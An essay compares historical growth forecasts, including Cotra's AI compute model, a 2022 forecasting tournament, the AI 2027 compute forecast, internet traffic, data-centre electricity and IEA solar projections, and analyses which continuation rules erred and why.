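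Ryan Carey calculated in 2018 that growth in training compute could last at most another 3.5 to 10 years before becoming too expensive, unless AI reshaped the economy. Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology updated the calculation in 2022 and found that, if the trend continued, the largest training run would cost as much as total US output by 2026. They thought growth might already have slowed.

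Growth in training compute slowed around 2018, at least three years before the earliest date in Carey's range. Carey based that range on what a very large company or a country could conceivably afford, but a single developer reached its own limit much sooner. GPT-3 cost roughly $5 million to train. Staying on the trend would have required a run 300 times larger, costing around $1.4 billion, and Microsoft's entire investment in OpenAI the year before was $1 billion.

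The measured trend was also sensitive to its start and end points. It began when researchers trained models on one or two chips, so they could increase compute quickly just by using more chips, and it ended with an unusually large game-playing system. Later analyses with more data found a doubling time of about six months.

Carey, Lohn and Musser were right that the 3.4-month doubling would end, but forecasters could infer little from that about how fast compute would grow afterward. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and GPT-6 Astra used over 3,000 times as much as GPT-3. Anyone who took the warnings as a reason to assume constant compute would have greatly underestimated it.

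In the late 1990s, executives at the telecoms company WorldCom said that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, and a US government report repeated the figure. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko of AT&T Labs checked it against network data and found that traffic was roughly doubling every year. Over three years, doubling every 100 days gives about 2,000-fold growth, while doubling every year gives eightfold growth. Telecoms companies laid far more fibre than they could use, and WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002.

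Internet traffic did double about every 100 days for a short time in 1995 and 1996, when the web was new. People who repeated the claim later were wrong about how fast traffic was growing by then. A better rule for extending the trend wouldn't have helped them much, because the error was already large after one year.

In a 1999 *Forbes* article, Peter Huber and Mark Mills overestimated both how much electricity computers used and how fast that use would grow. They estimated that computers and related equipment used 13% of US electricity, and expected the digital economy to need half of it within about a decade. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory then counted the equipment and its power use, and found a share of about 3%. Huber and Mills also gave too little weight to efficiency. Data centres used only about 2% of US electricity in 2010, although they did far more computation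 than in 1999.

Efficiency gains kept electricity use nearly flat only for a time. In 2016, the Berkeley researchers expected US data centres to use 73 terawatt-hours in 2020, only 4% more than in 2014. That forecast was reasonable for its horizon, but by 2023 AI had helped push consumption to 176 terawatt-hours. Extending the nearly flat trend for three more years would have given less than half the actual figure.

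### Cotra's spending path

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on AI timelines is often an example of a forecast that was too slow. Cotra estimated when developers could afford enough compute to train transformative AI, and put the median date for such AI at 2050. The spending forecast behind it has three stages:

1. Spending on the largest training run rises quickly to $1 billion in 2025.
2. It then doubles about every two years.
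3. When it reaches 1% of the output of the largest national economy, it grows only as fast as that economy, at 3% a year.

With US output of about $21 trillion in 2020, the path reaches the cap around 2042.

Cotra estimated future spending on training compute from what companies could pay. The leading technology companies had $50–100 billion in cash and market values close to $1 trillion, and Cotra thought they might borrow up to half their market value. A company could then spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a transformative project by 2040. Since the final training run might account for a tenth to a half of the total, Cotra settled on about $100 billion for its compute. To grow from $1 billion to that level in 15 years, spending would have to double roughly every two years.

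The $1 billion figure was about twice too high. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is $490 million. But Cotra also underestimated how much computation a dollar would buy, with a figure of 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP for 2025, when Grok 4's cost implies about 10¹⁸. The two errors nearly cancelled:

$1 billion × 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar = 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶, so the compute forecast was only 20% too low after five years.

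Correcting only the estimate of computation per dollar would have made the forecast worse. In 2022, Cotra raised that estimate to 3.8 × 10¹⁸. Hadshar lists the reasons in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*: newer chips were two to three times as powerful, large companies paid much less than the public rental price, and developers were using their chips more efficiently. At the new figure, $1 billion would buy a training run almost eight times as large as Grok 4's. But Cotra also said that a $1 billion run by 2025 now looked less likely.

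The forecast of slower growth after 2025 has also held up so far. If spending doubles every two years and the price of compute halves every 2.5, the largest training run grows 1.87-fold a year, from 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in mid-2025 to 8.7 × 10²⁶ in October 2026. GPT-6 Astra used almost 10²⁷. Fivefold yearly growth from Grok 4 would have given 3.7 × 10²⁷.

This is one comparison over 15 months, and it could easily be wrong. Cotra's forecast covers every completed run, including secret ones, and Cotra thought the largest unreleased model in 2020 was already two to eight times bigger than the largest published one. Training runs are also only part of developers' compute spending. OpenAI's total compute spending was on course to triple in 2026, far above the 41% annual growth Cotra forecast for the largest run. A forecaster who used Cotra's path for total AI investment would have slowed projected growth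 much too early.

### Where Cotra and Davidson went wrong

Astral Codex Ten explains the 2050 date by an underestimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra and Tom Davidson, who published an updated version of the model in 2023, expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but Epoch AI's data put actual growth at 10.7-fold. Algorithms improved threefold a year instead of the expected 1.3-fold, which accounts for about three-quarters of the gap on a logarithmic scale. Both forecasters were close on spending and the price of compute, but they didn't account for training runs getting longer.

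Cotra's main evidence on algorithms was a 2020 study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 model, had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months (a 1.7-fold improvement a year). Cotra assumed a slower rate, a halving every two to three and a half years, reasoning that researchers find it easier to improve on a narrow benchmark than on a general ability. Later research suggested the opposite, that matching AlexNet had become an easy task with few improvements left to find, while methods at the frontier still had plenty of room to improve.

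About 30% of the error on algorithms came from this adjustment, and the rest was already in the data. Cotra wrote that algorithmic progress had received the least research of the model's main inputs. A sensitivity test could have shown how much this input mattered, but the model used single values for it instead of a range.

Davidson's model gave a median of 2043 for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do essentially everything people can). John Crox, who graded the model in 2025, replaced its growth rates with Epoch AI's and got 2030, 13 years earlier. So the continuation rule for spending, the most disputed part of these forecasts, caused little of the error, at least up to 2025.

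### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts predicted risks to humanity and related trends. About 30 superforecasters estimated the compute cost of the largest AI training run, and their median for the end of 2024 was $35 million. Hadshar calculates that their answers for later years imply a doubling time of 8.4 years up to 2050.

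| Year | Superforecasters' median | Actual or estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | – | About $50 million (GPT-4) |
| 2024 | $35 million | About $260 million (interpolated) |
| 2025 | – | $490 million (Grok 4) |
| 2030 | $100 million | – |
| 2050 | About $300 million | – |

If costs grew 3.5-fold a year up to Grok 4, as the 2024 figure assumes, the median of $35 million was seven times too low. GPT-4 had already cost OpenAI more than that when it finished training in August 2022, before the tournament closed, but OpenAI didn't announce the model until the following March. Grok 4, trained three years after GPT-4, cost more than the superforecasters' median for 2050.

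Many participants applied a modest multiplier to the current training cost. They argued that training costs had been stable at around $10 million for several years, that technology companies were cutting budgets, and that better algorithms would reduce the need for compute. Those who gave higher figures started from company budgets and the cost of past megaprojects, as Cotra did. The tournament's experts, most of whom didn't specialise in AI, were generally about ten times closer to Cotra's figures than the superforecasters were.

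Assuming slower growth in spending makes a large difference over decades. From 2025 to 2050, spending grows eightfold if it doubles every 8.4 years, as the superforecasters expected, and about a thousandfold if it doubles every 2.5 years, which Hadshar gives as Cotra's overall rate. The superforecasters also expected the price of compute to halve every 4.1 years instead of every 2.5. Together, these two differences reduce the growth in compute over the period by a factor of about 2,000. With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gives a median of around 2090 for transformative AI instead of 2050, and the spending assumption contributes the most to this delay.

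### Solar power

The International Energy Agency's solar projections are the best-known case of forecasts that assumed too early that growth would level off. Year after year, the main scenario in the agency's *World Energy Outlook* projected that annual installations would stay close to their latest level or fall. This applies the constant-level rule to yearly additions, so total capacity still rises, but roughly in a straight line.

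The 2010 edition projected that world solar capacity would be about 180 gigawatts in 2024. Capacity passed that level around the start of 2015 and reached roughly 2,000 gigawatts by the end of 2024, about 11 times the projection. Yearly additions rose from under 20 gigawatts in 2010 to more than 450 in 2024.

The agency describes these scenarios as the result of government policies already in place or announced, not as forecasts. In 2010 most solar installations depended on subsidies, so the assumption that they would stop growing without new policies had some basis. But the price of panels fell by roughly 90% over the following decade, and solar became the cheapest source of new electricity in many places. People then bought panels for reasons the scenarios didn't cover.

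Extending the recent growth rate would also have failed. Solar capacity grew 1.5-fold a year, from about 5 gigawatts in 2005 to 40 in 2010. The table shows three rules applied from 2010 to 2024.

| Rule | Capacity in 2024 | Error |
|---|---|---|
| IEA scenario, nearly flat additions | 180 gigawatts | 11 times too low |
| Damped trend, φ = 0.9 | 700 gigawatts | 3 times too low |
| Damped trend, φ = 0.95 | 2,300 gigawatts | 15% too high |
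| Constant growth rate | 13,500 gigawatts | 7 times too high |

Light damping would have worked well, but nobody in 2010 could have known which value of φ to choose. Raising φ from 0.9 to 0.95 more than triples the result. The IEA's error gets more attention than the constant-growth error would have, although the two are similar in size.

### The AI 2027 compute forecast

In April 2025, Dean forecast that the world's stock of AI computing power would grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. The forecast accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress becomes extremely fast, but this part of the forecast doesn't depend on that scenario.

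Dean based the compute forecast on the supply chain, multiplying 1.35-fold yearly growth in chip efficiency by 1.65-fold yearly growth in chip production. The production figure came from advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, which Dean considered the tightest limits. The chip maker TSMC planned to expand packaging capacity 1.6-fold a year. Dean expected it to beat that plan and double capacity every year, then reduced the rate because newer chips would be harder to package.

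Epoch AI's quarterly sales estimates add up to about 6.9 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2024 and 12.6 million by mid-2025. Epoch AI found that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the following year, which puts the mid-2026 total at about 33 million.

| Date | Dean's forecast | Chips sold | Forecast compared with sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 8.5 million (estimate) | 6.9 million | 23% too high |
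| End of 2025 | 18 million | 20 million | 10% too low |
| Mid-2026 | 27 million (interpolated) | 33 million | 18% too low |
| End of 2027 | 100 million | – | – |

The forecast started too high and grew too slowly. Between the end of 2024 and mid-2026, sales raised the total 4.8-fold, compared with 3.2-fold in the forecast. The high starting level partly offset the slow growth. If Dean's figures refer to chips in operation, the forecast was more accurate: assuming a one-quarter delay between sale and use, around 26 million H100-equivalents were running in mid-2026, almost exactly as forecast.

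The 100 million figure now looks likely to be reached, and may be a little low. To reach it on time, the computing power of chips sold each quarter would have to grow only about 60% a year from mid-2026. If that quarterly total keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI has measured since 2024, sales will pass 100 million in the third quarter of 2027 and reach about 135 million by the end of that year.

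Dean's forecast for the leading developer has also been accurate. It put OpenAI at 460,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and projected that the leader's compute would grow 3.4-fold a year, which gives 1.6 million at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's estimate is 1.7 million.

Dean projected that spending on AI data centres would reach $600 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027, but AI capex is already about $1 trillion in 2026. Compute has exceeded the forecast by much less, so each unit has cost more than Dean expected, although some of the money is for data centres that will open later.

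All of this tests a forecast over 15 months, a period over which most rules do reasonably well. The long-range part begins after 2027, when Dean expects a shortage of wafers, the silicon discs on which manufacturers make chips, to cut growth in chip production from 1.65-fold to 1.25-fold a year. Nobody can check the timing of that slowdown before 2028. If chip efficiency keeps improving 1.35-fold a year, total output of computing power would grow 1.7-fold a year after the slowdown.

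### Limits, falling costs and demand

The table compares the forecasts by continuation rule. For the two open-ended trends, it uses the extrapolations above.

| Forecast | Rule | Predicted | Observed | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's trend, to July 2025 | Constant growth rate | 2.7 × 10³¹ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 55,000 times too high |
| Internet traffic, over three years | Constant growth rate | 2,000-fold | 8-fold | 250 times too high |
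| Digital share of US electricity, around 2010 | Continued fast growth | 50% | Well under 10% | Over 5 times too high |
| Tournament, largest run in 2024 | Nearly constant level | $35 million | About $260 million | 7 times too low |
| IEA, solar capacity in 2024 | Constant yearly additions | 180 gigawatts | About 2,000 gigawatts | 11 times too low |
| Cotra, largest run in 2025 | Fast growth, then slower | 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 20% too low |
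| Dean, chips by mid-2026 | Constant growth rate | 27 million | 33 million | 18% too low |

The largest errors are overestimates, partly for an arithmetic reason. A forecast that assumes a driver grows tenfold a year can overshoot the true value by far more than a flat forecast can undershoot it.

The two most accurate forecasts both identified a limit. Cotra started from company finances, and Dean started from packaging and memory. The tournament's low forecasts had no comparable basis. Technology companies held more than $35 billion in cash, so a lack of money couldn't have kept training runs at $35 million. The IEA treated the extent of government support as a limit, but it stopped being one as panels became cheaper. People who extended the internet and OpenAI trends often didn't consider limits at all, and Carey's answer shows that the relevant limit may be a single company's budget.

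Falling costs help sustain growth because the same budget buys more each year. Forecasters who assumed that solar installations or training budgets would stay flat underestimated this effect. But efficiency can also reduce the need for an input. Computers used less electricity per computation each year, which for two decades kept their total electricity use far below Huber and Mills's forecast. The effect therefore depends on whether the forecast covers an output that is getting cheaper, such as computation, or an input that is used more efficiently, such as electricity.

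**Did cheaper supply bring in enough new demand?** If the price of something halves and people buy more than twice as much, spending rises. In Epoch AI's figures, spending on AI chips keeps growing even as each dollar buys more performance, though some of that demand comes from better AI models and would exist without cheaper chips. Solar panels also attracted many new buyers as prices fell. Internet traffic kept growing after the fibre boom, but not nearly fast enough to fill the new cables, even though prices collapsed.

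These three questions explain the seven cases fairly well, but explanations are easy to find once the outcome is known. In 2010, for instance, a careful analyst could have argued that solar's fall in price was about to end. Asking the questions would not have revealed Cotra's error on algorithms either, because that error came from a poorly researched growth rate.

### Memorable failures are a biased sample

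People remember forecasts that failed spectacularly. Charts of the IEA's flat solar projections are famous, while Cotra's compute figure for 2025, which was nearly right, gets little attention because the report's final date looks wrong. A list of well-known cases therefore makes forecasts seem less accurate than they are, and it is not a reliable guide to whether forecasters more often put the end of growth too early or too late.

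Technologies that succeeded are also more likely to be chosen as examples. People often cite solar power as a warning against pessimism because it kept getting cheaper, but nuclear power, which Farmer and Lafond left out of their tests, would be a warning against optimism.

A fairer sample includes every forecast that a group made on a given date, not just the ones people remember. The 2022 tournament provides a small sample of this kind, because superforecasters gave figures for all three inputs in Hadshar's comparison with Cotra's forecasts. Their figures were too low for both spending and computation per dollar. Epoch AI's 2023 estimate of computation per dollar was already six times their median for 2024, though the question asked about retail prices and large buyers pay less. They expected better algorithms to halve the compute needed for a fixed result every 1.6 years, which was faster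 than Cotra's two to three and a half years but slower than Epoch AI's December 2022 estimate of nine months.

All three forecasts underestimated growth, but the errors aren't independent, since the same people made all three forecasts a few months before ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed what investors were willing to fund. A 1999 tournament with questions about internet traffic and fibre might well have produced three overestimates.
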